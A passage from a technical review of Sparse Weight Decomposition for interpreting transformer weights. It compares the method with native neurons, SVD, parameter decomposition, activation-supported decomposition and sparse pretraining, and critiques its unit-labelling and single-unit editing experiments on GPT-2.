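Many of these weights are side effects of fitting so many connections through a residual stream with only 256 coordinates. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output makes "utions" more likely, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Weights like this, which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions, are called interference weights. Someone who read only the largest weights would mistake this one for a pattern the model had learned from the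 text.

The analysis uses two measures to separate useful weights from interference. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when one removes the weight. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the predictions, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average over text of Varₚ(a),

where a lists the amounts the weight adds to each logit, and Varₚ is the variance of those amounts under the model's token probabilities p. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of one token. If that token has a probability of 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and the effect is 0.125. If its probability is one in a million, the effect is only 0.0000005. A large weight can therefore be harmless if it always supports a token that the rest of the model rules out.

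Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raises the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raises it by 0.1. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, and the helpful weights alone outnumber the parameters in the original transformer. Because better filtering still leaves so many weights, the paper suggests looking for a better set of units instead.

A nonzero weight in SWD is not necessarily useful. The active-edge count includes every edge of a selected unit, even those with no effect on the task. Measuring each edge's effectiveness on the task's prompts would show how many could be removed, and might give much smaller circuits from the same units. It would also show whether the solver, which selects entries by size during fitting, has kept the connections that matter.

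Another approach learns the features and their connections together. A trainable mask connects each transcoder feature to only a small set of earlier features, so both the activations and the unit-to-unit wiring are sparse. SWD has neither kind of sparsity. However, this approach requires more training, and errors in the early features accumulate as later features build on them.

### The case for native neurons

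SWD and transcoders both assume that the model's own neurons are poor units of analysis. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers were wrong to blame superposition for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the view he now rejects.

Cammarata's alternative explanation is that a neuron starts with one pattern and grows into related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its inputs look unrelated to anyone who hasn't followed the steps. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a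 working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

The estimate is lower for older models. GPT-2 XL is a larger version of the model used in most of the SWD experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, compared with the 1.7% he had managed to interpret in 2023. The two figures come from different methods. The sampling error in the 70% figure is about two percentage points, but the judgment of what counts as one meaning is a much larger source of uncertainty.

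In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (sets of MLPs, only some of which the model uses for each token), and the loss rose by 2.9%. So although neurons are rarely exactly zero, only a small share of them matter much on any one input. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, and its simulation of the neuron's strong activations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

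These tests are more informative than a percentage of "clean" neurons because they check whether a description predicts something. The 95% figure is fairly easy to reach if random text rarely resembles what activates the neuron. It would be harder to tell apart similar passages when only some of them activate it. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) quotes him as calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that explaining part of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture, since neurons could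 behave quite differently in combination. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses the choice of test prompts. Interpretability is meant partly to anticipate problems in unexpected situations, where a description that works on ordinary text may fail.

Even a weaker version of Cammarata's claim matters for SWD. At s = 0.5, an average unit in GPT-2's MLP output matrix reads from 1,344 neurons. If most of those neurons have a clear meaning, a unit that combines them into one number may be harder to understand than the neurons themselves.

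Neurons also do well on SWD's measures. Using them as units leaves the model unchanged, so the CE delta is zero and no fitting is needed. Each neuron has 769 edges in the output matrix, so 16 neurons would have 12,304, almost exactly as many as the SWD greater-than circuit.

None of this shows that neurons would do better than SWD. A neuron can be easy to describe and still contribute little to a task, and a behaviour spread over hundreds of easily described neurons would still need a large circuit. Arora and colleagues found small circuits of neurons, but not on the same tasks and layers as SWD. Yan and colleagues could settle the question for their own experiments by ranking the 3,072 neurons with the same score and applying the same ablations.

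## Comparison with other weight-based methods

Besides neurons, ordinary linear algebra can provide units from a trained weight matrix without any further training. Parameter decomposition uses much more computation to learn units from the weights, and sparse pretraining trains a new model whose weights are mostly zero. These alternatives differ from SWD in what they assume about a network's parts, how much computation they need, and what a researcher can learn from them about the model.

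### Exact dense factorizations

A standard routine quickly computes the SVD of the GPT-2 matrix, giving 768 orthogonal rank-one terms that sum exactly to the matrix. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) introduces Native Network Anatomy (NaNA), which uses these terms as circuit units. In each unit, one singular vector detects a pattern in the input and the other determines what the unit adds to the output. NaNA scores a unit by how strongly the input activates it and how much it supports a chosen next token. Xue and Andrzejak report that on the GPT-2 family NaNA is orders of magnitude faster than training a substitute network.

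Using SVD to find a layer's functional parts assumes that those parts are orthogonal, but nothing in training makes them so. For example, a model might learn one path from input h₁ to the output direction (1, 0) and another from h₂ to (0.8, 0.6). The SVD of this matrix has one unit that reads h₁ + h₂ and another that reads h₁ − h₂, so both units mix the two paths equally. A sparse factorization with five nonzeros can give each path its own unit. If the superposition hypothesis is right, overlapping directions like these are common.

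Ahmad and colleagues also use singular vectors, but select them with learned masks. For attention, they decompose the combined query-key and value-output matrices. They fold each layer's bias into its matrix by adding a constant input, whereas SWD leaves the biases outside its factors, so no unit accounts for them.

SWD circuits could be small because any factorization provides convenient units, whether or not the factors are sparse. To test this, Yan and colleagues factorize GPT-2's layer-8 MLP output matrix W in two exact, dense ways as controls, and apply the same scoring and mean ablation as for SWD. The first control is the full SVD. The second uses a random orthogonal matrix Q, with B = Q and A = WQᵀ, so that AB = W because QᵀQ is the identity. They average the results of the second control over ten random choices of Q.

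SWD reaches the same sufficiency and necessity drop with fewer active edges than either dense control. Yan and colleagues conclude that the sparse connections matter, not just the factorization. As with transcoders, however, part of this result follows from the definitions, because a dense unit has 2.5 times as many edges as an average SWD unit at s = 0.5. The number of selected units is more informative. SWD needs fewer units in most comparisons, but both dense controls are competitive on IOI, and on docstring when the target is a small necessity drop.

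A rough calculation suggests why even random directions do well. Suppose the prompts shift the layer's output along one direction, while the task margin rises fastest along another. A random unit's contribution is then proportional to the product of its alignments with these two directions. About half the products are positive, and a few are large. If the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.05, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, so the layer's net effect is small and the ten largest positive products add up to roughly all of it. With a cosine similarity of 0.5, matching the net effect takes around 200 units.

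A random basis can produce a tiny circuit when the layer contributes little to the task. IOI may be an example, because it relies heavily on attention heads. SWD's low unit counts are better evidence on tasks where random directions need many more units than SWD does.

SWD also differs from the dense controls in that its solver uses calibration activations. The zero-data factors, like the SVD, come from W alone, so comparing them with the dense controls would separate the effect of sparsity from that of calibration. Yan and colleagues plot the zero-data circuits beside transcoders but not beside the dense controls.

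### Learned parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition is based on the idea that a network uses only some of its learned mechanisms on any one input. It aims to split the weights into components so that only a few are needed for each input and the rest can be removed.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, describe how parameter decomposition developed. In 2025, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) used components that could each be as large as the whole network. Later that year, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) replaced them with rank-one pieces of single matrices and tested these by random ablation. In 2026, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) added deliberately damaging ablations and was the first of the three to decompose a complete transformer language model.

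Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduce VPD. It writes each matrix as

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C + Δ.

Like an SWD unit, each P is a rank-one component with a read vector and a write vector, but its vectors are dense. The number of components, C, can be larger than the rank of W, so the decomposition can represent features in superposition. Adding the remainder Δ makes the sum exactly equal to W, and a penalty keeps Δ small.

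A second neural network, the selector, uses the input to give each component an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests these values during training by multiplying each component by a mask m between g and 1. A component with importance 1 is therefore always kept in full, while one with importance 0 can take any mask from 0 to 1. The masked model's predictions must stay close to the original's in KL divergence. One penalty lowers the total importance, so that few components count as necessary. Another grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a component is used, which discourages merging two unrelated mechanisms into one component.

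The choice of masks matters because components can cancel each other. Suppose 100 components each add 0.5 to a logit and 100 others each subtract 0.5. Removing all 200 changes nothing, so they would all appear unnecessary in a test that removes them together. Independent random masks would typically change the logit by about 2, because most of the errors cancel. A mask that keeps the positive components and removes the negative ones changes it by 50. VPD searches for such masks by gradient ascent, which forces the selector to mark the components as important.

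SWD's sufficiency test also ablates all the unselected units together, so it can miss units whose effects cancel each other. An adversarial search over partial ablations would expose these units and would work on existing SWD factors without refitting.

Bushnaq and colleagues apply VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They report that it achieves a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders trained with standard objectives, and that its components are about as interpretable. VPD also shows less feature splitting, in which one broad feature breaks into several narrow ones. In attention, many components span several heads, and some combine into recognizable operations, such as detecting "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers also edit the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

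This result is more ambitious than a task circuit because the components must account for the model's behaviour on general text and under many ablations. It also takes much more computation, and the model is smaller than GPT-2 Small.

### Decomposing only what a chosen input uses

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation with targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), which decomposes only the mechanisms active on chosen text. Running VPD on that text alone leaves the components poorly determined, because narrow text produces activations in only some directions. A component's effect in the other directions is unconstrained, so removing it could damage unrelated behaviour.

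tPD avoids this by training on two streams of text. On the chosen text, a few rank-one components must reproduce the model's output while an adversary ablates the rest of the matrix. On general text, the rest of the matrix stays in place, and a penalty discourages using the components. In a toy model with 100 known mechanisms, tPD recovered the three that the target inputs used in about 500 steps, compared with about 2,500 for the full decomposition.

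On the four-layer model from the VPD work, tPD extracted the components for CSS, a language for styling web pages. It found 1,638 components, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition, and used about 7% of the computation. A model made only of these components had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. This difference shows that the components are largely specific to CSS, although a KL divergence of 0.6 means that the model is far from an exact copy of the original even on CSS.

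Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted two lines of Python in a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 Small. The lines import the libraries numpy and pandas under the short names "np" and "pd". Removing the components specific to these lines stopped the model from completing them but barely changed its output on other text (KL below 0.01). When they then swapped the write vectors of two pairs of components, the model began to import numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np". Training had not optimized for this swap, so its success is good evidence that the components carry the association. They caution that short memorized sequences are easy targets and that tPD may miss redundant mechanisms.

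One pair of SWD factors serves every task, whereas tPD needs a new training run for each target. However, tPD needs only examples of the text to explain, not right and wrong answers. In a tPD control without general text, the components reproduced the target outputs correctly, but removing them did heavy damage on other text. SWD's necessity test would not reveal this problem, because it measures only the loss of task margin.

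### How SWD was compared with VPD

Yan and colleagues trained the original VPD on up to 1.64 billion tokens to replace GPT-2's layer-8 MLP output matrix, but its cross-entropy never came close enough to SWD's for a matched circuit comparison. For the circuit tests, they instead used a variant, VPD-Recon-CI, which minimises the squared error in the replaced matrix's output rather than the KL divergence in the model's predictions.

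The variant matches SWD closely on GPT-2 and acceptably on the Qwen2.5 models. It misses the 0.001 tolerance on Qwen3.5-27B, where Yan and colleagues keep it only as a reference.

| Model | VPD-Recon-CI components | Training tokens | CE delta | Difference from SWD, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3,072 | 4.19 million | 0.000873 | −0.00002 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12,288 | 16.78 million | 0.000729 | −0.00049 |
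| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12,288 | 4.19 million | 0.001186 | +0.00045 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12,288 | 16.78 million | 0.000906 | +0.00017 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 12,288 | 200 million | 0.001847 | +0.00227 |

SWD needs fewer active edges and fewer units than the variant on all four GPT-2 tasks. This supports SWD over the variant, but it is weak evidence about VPD, because the variant's objective consists only of the local error and a penalty on total importance, without the adversarial ablations that distinguish VPD from its predecessors. Bushnaq and colleagues also find circuits for a specific behaviour by re-optimizing the importance values for that behaviour, while Yan and colleagues rank the components once with SWD's score.

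Yan and colleagues also measure fidelity differently for VPD and SWD. VPD's components and remainder add up to W exactly, so the CE delta would be zero with all of them active. They measure VPD's delta after the selector has reduced or removed the components it rates as unimportant for each token. SWD has no selector, so they measure its delta with all 768 units active.

They attribute the original VPD's poor fit to its objective, which targets the model's predictions rather than the matrix's output. But the objective alone can't explain why VPD also had the worst KL divergence in those predictions, the quantity its fidelity term minimises. The importance penalty may have been too strong, or the training signal may have been hard to learn from after passing through the later layers. Trying several penalty strengths would help distinguish these explanations.

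Counting edges puts VPD at the same disadvantage as transcoders, because its components are dense too. But the count also favors VPD by leaving out the selector, a second network that decides when to use each component, even though the replacement can't run without it. SWD's units are always available and need no selector, so an SWD circuit is simpler to describe in full.

### Whether one linear map has parts to find

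A more basic objection to decomposing a single matrix is that the same matrix multiplies every input, and nothing inside the multiplication switches on or off. If the inputs varied equally and independently in all directions, any rotation of the units would describe the layer equally well, and nearly every unit would affect the output on nearly every input. No amount of training would then produce a smaller set of parts that preserved the layer's output.

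Any real structure must come from the inputs that occur or from how later layers use the output. Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD to an SVD that has more components than the matrix's rank and groups parts of the matrix by their downstream effects. VPD-Recon-CI and SWD use a local reconstruction loss, which does not account for those effects.

The usual reply is that real inputs are far from uniform. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that weights have no effect on an input when they read only from directions orthogonal to its activations. If each text activates only a few directions, even a linear matrix can have parts that matter only on some texts.

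This reply helps SWD less than it helps methods that train on individual activations, because SWD's solver receives only the Gram matrix. Two sets of activations can have the same Gram matrix, and so get the same factors from SWD, even if a few features explain each input in one set and no such features exist in the other.

SWD instead assumes that mechanisms are sparse in the network's own coordinates. This is reasonable for neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, but harder to justify for the residual stream. If we ignore the normalization layers, a researcher could rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing what the model computes. SVD would still find the same units, rotated, but SWD could find different ones because it would look for write vectors that are sparse in the new coordinates. Running SWD on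 such a rotated model would show how much its circuits depend on the coordinates.

Decomposing a random matrix with similar statistics would be another useful control. The solver returns factors with the requested number of nonzeros for any matrix, so sparse factors alone don't establish that the model contained sparse mechanisms. A much smaller error on the trained matrix than on the random one would be evidence of structure in the weights.

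### Components tied to activation features

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses activations to choose among the possible decompositions. Its method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), learns rank-one weight components together with a dictionary of residual stream features. Each component shares a coordinate with one feature and is active only when that feature is. Training requires the active features to reconstruct the residual stream and the active components to reconstruct the weight matrix's output, with an average of 32 active per token.

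Both ASPD and SWD describe units as reading and writing, but an SWD unit's read vector lists the neurons or residual coordinates it uses, while an ASPD component reads or writes features learned from activations. These features may be easier to name, but errors in the feature dictionary also affect the weight components. ASPD also trains on 2 billion tokens per matrix, about 120,000 times as many as SWD uses for its main GPT-2 factors.

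To test whether the components are interpretable, Cao and colleagues give a language model four texts that activate a component and one that activates a different component. The language model has to pick the odd one out, and random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder in the same framework | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
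| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with a local reconstruction loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

VPD does no better than guessing on Gemma and barely better on Qwen. This result and the poor fit that Yan and colleagues found suggest that VPD is hard to apply to single matrices of larger pretrained models. However, both results come from groups proposing a competing method, and neither group tested VPD on the model it was developed for. Cao and colleagues also use a different matrix in each model: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2, an MLP output matrix in Gemma and an attention output matrix in Qwen. VPD's weaker performance on Gemma and Qwen than on GPT-2 could therefore reflect the type of matrix as well as the size of the model.

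In the last row, adding the local loss improves VPD's score on every model. Contrary to the objection to local decomposition, local training therefore does not prevent VPD from finding meaningful components. But the gains are small, and the scores on Gemma and Qwen stay close to chance, so ASPD's advantage probably comes more from its feature dictionary than from the local loss.

To test a whole model, Cao and colleagues decompose 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 components and study IOI. (There are 72 matrices rather than 48 because they count the query, key and value matrices separately.) Without training on labels for the circuit, they find components that match known steps: detecting a repeated name, reducing attention to it, and copying the remaining name. Removing one query-key pair from the weights largely suppresses the attention pattern for the second step. These findings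 connect weights to a mechanism that earlier researchers had already worked out, which SWD's IOI circuit sizes don't do.

ASPD scores connections between components in different layers by multiplying the alignment of a write vector and a later read vector by the average activity of the first component when the second is active. This rules out pairs that could interact but are never active together. The same score could rank connections between SWD units, but it would rule out fewer pairs because nearly every SWD unit is always active.

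Cao and colleagues describe SVD methods and SWD as "limited in interpretability", but they don't test SWD. Their odd-one-out test would be a natural way to check this claim for SWD, with a threshold to decide when an SWD unit counts as active.

### Training with sparse weights

Sparse pretraining avoids the question of which factorization is right. The network is trained with few nonzero weights from the start, so its own neurons and attention channels serve as the units. Gao and colleagues, who found the 16-fold reduction in circuit size, describe a 12-node circuit that decides whether a string in Python code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One early neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes their type. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type to the position where the string ends. The whole computation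 can be followed, which is rarely possible for a circuit in a dense model.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) test weight-sparse transformers one weight at a time, without choosing a task. They set a weight to zero and collect the text positions where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short program to identify those positions. To pass, the program must select no more than half of all positions. Restoring the weight only at the selected positions must undo at least 75% of the extra loss caused by zeroing it, and restoring it only at the others must undo no more than 25%.

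On fresh text, about 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model pass reliably, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. In a closer comparison, between two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, the rates are 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. The repeated checks on fresh text greatly affect these rates. In Pythia, 12% of weights pass on the text the descriptions came from, compared with the 0.4% that pass reliably on fresh text.

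Part of the gap may arise because individual weights in a dense model tend to have smaller effects, so any description has less to explain. Running the same test on the nonzero entries of SWD's factors would show whether they behave more like weights from a sparse model or a dense one.

Sparse training takes a lot of compute, and it produces a different model from the one people want to understand. Gao and colleagues try to connect the two with bridges, which are learned maps between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. A researcher can change an understandable unit in the sparse model, translate the change through the bridge, and check whether the dense model responds as expected. In early tests, it sometimes did. But the sparse model could still do the task differently from the dense one, and each pair of models needs its own trained bridge. SWD doesn't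 need a bridge because its factors directly replace the dense matrix.

### The full-model comparison

Yan and colleagues compare SWD with training a sparse model from scratch, using a model with GPT-2 Small's dimensions. They train the sparse model on FineWeb-Edu and stop when it has almost exactly as many nonzero weights as the fine-tuned SWD replacement.

| | Fine-tuned SWD | Sparse pretraining |
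|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Trained GPT-2 Small | Random weights |
| Nonzero weights in the 48 matrices | 26,770,800 | 26,770,920 |
| Tokens used | 20.57 million | 2,884 million |
| Held-out cross-entropy | 3.44 | 3.45 |

The sparse model and the SWD model predict text about equally well, but SWD uses 1/140 as many tokens. Their circuits are roughly similar in size on the greater-than and pronoun tasks. On docstring and IOI, ablating the sparse model's selected units barely lowers the margin or raises it, while ablating the SWD circuits still has clear effects.

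The token count leaves out GPT-2's pretraining. OpenAI trained it on about 40 gigabytes of web text, or roughly 10 billion tokens at four bytes each, so even one pass would use over three times as many tokens as the sparse model was trained on. The comparison is reasonable for someone who wants to understand an existing model, because the pretraining is already done, but it doesn't show that training a dense model and then factorizing it takes less compute than training a sparse one.

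The sparse model had also not finished training. Its run was planned for 5 billion tokens, with the weights becoming sparser until 4 billion, but Yan and colleagues evaluated it at 2.884 billion. By their formula, the learning rate was then still about 76% of its base value. Loss usually falls noticeably as the learning rate approaches zero, so a run planned to finish with the same number of weights would probably reach a loss below 3.45. However, the sparse model had the advantage of training only on the corpus used for the test.

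The circuit results need even more caution because the only candidate units in the sparse model are its 36,864 MLP neurons. Ablating only these neurons could easily miss the attention heads that IOI depends on, and would exclude the attention channels in Gao and colleagues' 12-node circuit. SWD's full-model replacement also factorizes the attention matrices, so it provides units in attention.

Another possibility is that the sparse model can't do these two tasks. FineWeb-Edu may have contained too little Python code for it to learn the docstring task. If the model's margin is close to zero before ablation, there is little for an ablation to remove. Yan and colleagues report necessity drops but not the sparse model's margins, which would show whether it can do the tasks.

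Even with these problems fixed, the experiment wouldn't compare SWD with sparse training at its best. This model is far less sparse than the sparsest ones Gao and colleagues trained, and Yan and colleagues turn off the activation sparsity used in the original method. A more direct test would apply SWD to the dense models that Gao and colleagues trained for comparison, and look for circuits on the same Python tasks. This would show how much of the 16-fold reduction SWD can recover after training.

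## Interpreting and intervening on single units

A small circuit helps people understand a model only if they can work out what its units do. Yan and colleagues examine individual SWD units in four studies of GPT-2 Small. They label units based on the text that activates them, edit the model through one unit, trace a unit's effect on an attention head, and measure how much units interact. The studies use different sets of factors, so the same unit number can refer to unrelated units across studies.

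### What the greater-than units respond to

The labelling study covers the MLP output matrices of all 12 layers, which have 9,208 usable units. Yan and colleagues rank these units by their attribution score on the greater-than task and list the top three in layers 6, 8 and 10. They then run the model on 2,048 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and collect the 20 passages where each unit's activation is largest in magnitude. GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, summarises each unit's passages as a short label, which plays no part in the ranking.

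| Layer | Unit | Rank among 9,208 | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | c380 | 108 | 10.2 | measure/unit |
| 6 | c723 | 129 | 9.7 | punctuation/function |
| 6 | c558 | 152 | 9.3 | mixed lexical |
| 8 | c264 | 76 | 11.3 | quantity |
| 8 | c511 | 84 | 11.0 | measure/place |
| 8 | c728 | 123 | 9.8 | event/time |
| 10 | c757 | 32 | 14.4 | numeric/year |
| 10 | c627 | 63 | 11.8 | species/name |
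| 10 | c481 | 85 | 10.9 | numeric/year |

Yan and colleagues focus on the top two units in each layer. Four of these six units have labels related to numbers or measurements, which fits a task about comparing years. The passages for c380 include "a carapace length of 15 mm", and those for c757 include "published in 1758". The other two units respond to commas and to fragments of species names.

The text sample makes this result hard to interpret. The printed passages mention carapaces, larvae and *Homarus*, the lobster genus, so much of the sample seems to come from an article about lobsters. Such articles contain many lengths, depths and dates, and these could easily appear in several of the top 20 passages for a unit unrelated to the task. The sample is also too small to separate similar units. For example, the passage "published in 1758" appears under both c264 ("quantity") and c757 ("numeric/year").

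Whether four out of six is surprising depends on how often other units get number labels. If 10% of units get them, a random set of six would include at least four about 0.1% of the time. The chance rises to 7% if 30% of units get them, and to 34% if half do. Yan and colleagues do not report labels for a comparison group of low-ranked or random units. The README of *Sparse Weight Decomposition* lists unit inspection as part of the pipeline, so labelling such a group should take little extra work.

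The audit also leaves out the 31 highest-scoring units, which would be more informative about the circuit. They are all in the other nine layers, and the best-ranked unit in the three audited layers is 32nd overall.

Even a correct label may not explain how a unit helps with the task. Every greater-than prompt contains a year, so a unit that only detects years would have nearly the same activation on all of them. It could score highly and still have almost no effect when mean-ablated, like the constant unit in the invented pronoun example. A unit can help compare two years only if its activation depends on which year the prompt contains. Plotting the activations of c757 and c481 against the starting year would show whether they vary with it.

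SWD units can have positive or negative activations, and a large negative activation pushes the output in the opposite direction from a large positive one. Ranking passages by activation magnitude can therefore mix passages where the unit has opposite effects. Labelling the positive and negative sides separately, as Cammarata does for neurons, would avoid this.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) shows how to test such labels for signals that one part of a model sends to an attention head, affecting where the head attends. A language model describes each signal from the passages where it is strongest. A second language model then judges whether the description fits each passage in a mix of those passages and random ones. A signal counts as interpretable if the judge accepts the description significantly more often for the strongest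 passages, after a correction for the number of signals tested. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of 13,406 signals pass, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

Over a third of the GPT-2 descriptions therefore fail a fairly lenient test. A language model asked to summarise 20 passages will usually produce a description that can look convincing even if it doesn't distinguish those passages from others. The SWD labels have not been tested this way. They are hypotheses, as Yan and colleagues call them, and may apply only to text like the sample. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* notes that earlier research found components with different functions on different kinds of input.

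### Editing the model through one read vector

The second study uses a single unit to change a prediction. The prompt is "The opposite of up is", the right answer is "down", and the wrong alternative is "left". Yan and colleagues edit the original GPT-2 matrix rather than its sparse replacement so they can compare editing methods on the same model. The unit, c205, comes from a separate factorization of the layer-8 MLP output matrix at s = 0.75, fitted on 131,072 tokens of WikiText-2.

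Let h* be the input to this matrix at the end of the prompt, and let a be the read vector of c205. The model has an output vector for each token, and d is the vector for "down" minus the vector for "left". Adding a multiple of d to the residual stream therefore favours "down" over "left". The edited matrix is

W′ = W + α·a·dᵀ/‖d‖.

For any input h, this adds α(h·a)·dᵀ/‖d‖ to the layer's output. The dot product of that addition with d is α(h·a)‖d‖, which Yan and colleagues call the local shift. To get a local shift of δ on the chosen prompt, they set

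α = δ / ((h*·a)‖d‖).

With z(h) = h·a for the activation of c205, the local shift on any other input is then

δ · z(h) / z(h*).

So the edit has little effect on other text if c205 is much more active on the chosen prompt than elsewhere. The edit is the same as adding α·dᵀ/‖d‖ to the unit's write vector.

The largest requested shift, δ = 3, raises the final margin by only 0.216, from 3.261 to 3.477, or about 7% of the request. Part of the loss probably comes from the final normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. The three later layers can also alter the shift. The model already gave "down" about 26 times the probability of "left", and the edit raises that ratio to about 32, so it strengthens a correct answer without changing which answer ranks first.

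The side effects are small. The average KL divergence from the original model's next-token predictions is 0.00004 on seven unrelated factual prompts and 0.00002 on a separate sample of 504 tokens.

Yan and colleagues compare the edit with three others. The first uses a randomly chosen unit, c540. The second, which they call an oracle, uses the prompt's own activation, h*, as its read direction. The third is rank-4 LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to a weight matrix.

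| Edit | Read direction | Write direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | h* | d | Best trade-off between margin change and KL |
| c205 | Read vector of c205 | d | Second best |
| c540 | Read vector of c540 | d | More KL than c205 for a similar margin increase |
| Rank-4 LoRA | Learned | Learned | Larger margin changes, much higher KL |

These results support only a narrow conclusion, because the edit takes its read vector from the unit but its write direction d from the two answer tokens. The result would be the same if the unit's own write vector pointed in a completely different direction. The experiment therefore shows that c205's read vector can single out this prompt reasonably well, but not that c205 normally helps the model answer "down". Scaling the unit's activation up and down without replacing its write vector would test whether it does. Vigouroux and Sharkey's numpy and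 pandas swap is a stronger test, because both the read and the write directions came from the learned components.

The way the units were chosen also favours c205. Yan and colleagues screened eight combinations of prompt, answer and alternative, keeping the top 24 units for each, for up to 192 candidates. They looked for units with a positive activation on the prompt and a write vector aligned with the answer, and also considered stored task scores. In contrast, they drew c540 at random from units whose activation magnitude on the prompt was between the 35th and 85th percentiles.

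That range matters because the local shift depends on the unit's activation. Suppose two units typically have an activation of 1 on other text, but on the chosen prompt the first has an activation of 4 and the second has 1. For the same local shift on the prompt, the second unit produces four times the shift on other text. KL grows roughly with the square of a small change, so the second unit's side effects are about 16 times as large. Strong activation on the prompt could therefore explain much of c205's advantage over c540. A fairer control would use many random units with about the same activation on the prompt as c205.

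The LoRA comparison is weak for a different reason. Yan and colleagues train 15,360 parameters on one prompt for 180 steps. Their published settings penalize the size of the update but not changes to predictions on other prompts, so there is little reason to expect the edit to be local. Penalizing those changes too would make LoRA a better benchmark.

The oracle is also easy to use because it needs only h*, which a single run of the prompt provides. The c205 edit needs h* too, to set α. Someone who only wants to change this answer would do better to use the oracle and skip the factorization.

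The oracle is also not the best possible edit of this kind. For a fixed effect on h*, the read vector that minimises the average squared shift on ordinary text is proportional to G⁻¹h*ᵀ, where G is the Gram matrix of the layer's inputs. SWD already computes G to fit its factors, so this baseline would be easy to add.

The seven test prompts may also miss the most likely damage. The edit mainly changes the logits of "down", "left" and tokens with similar output vectors, which probably have very low probabilities after an unrelated factual prompt. Raising a token's logit by 1 produces a KL of about 0.00007 if its probability is 0.0001, but about 0.12 if its probability is 0.3. The prompt "The opposite of right is" would be a much harder test, because the correct answer is "left" and the edit lowers that token's logit. Because c205, c540 and the oracle share a write direction, this problem affects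 them equally. It therefore weakens the claim of small side effects more than the comparison between units.

### A query unit in one attention head

An SWD unit in GPT-2's combined query, key and value matrix has one read vector, while its write vector has separate parts for the queries, keys and values of each of the layer's 12 heads. For one head, write pₐ for the part of unit a's write vector that contributes to the query, and r_b for the part of unit b's write vector that contributes to the key. The query at position t and the key at position u are then

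q_t = Σₐ zₐ(h_t)·pₐ and k_u = Σ_b z_b(h_u)·r_b.

The attention score is their dot product divided by √64, because each head has 64 dimensions. Multiplying out the two sums gives

score_tu = Σₐ,b zₐ(h_t)·z_b(h_u)·γₐb, where γₐb = (pₐ·r_b)/√64.

Each term belongs to one pair of units. The coefficient γₐb depends only on the weights, and the activations determine how much the pair contributes at a given pair of positions. With 768 units, a head has 589,824 such pairs. (GPT-2 also adds constant biases to the queries and keys, which the expansion printed by Yan and colleagues leaves out.)

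Yan and colleagues narrow these down with the factors from the full-model replacement. For each of the model's 144 heads, they keep the 16 query units and the 16 key units with the largest write vectors. They then choose the five pairs per head with the largest |γ| and evaluate each pair on three prompts, for 2,160 evaluations (144 × 5 × 3). The clearest case is the pair of query unit q266 and key unit k64 in layer 9, head 3, on the prompt "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked".

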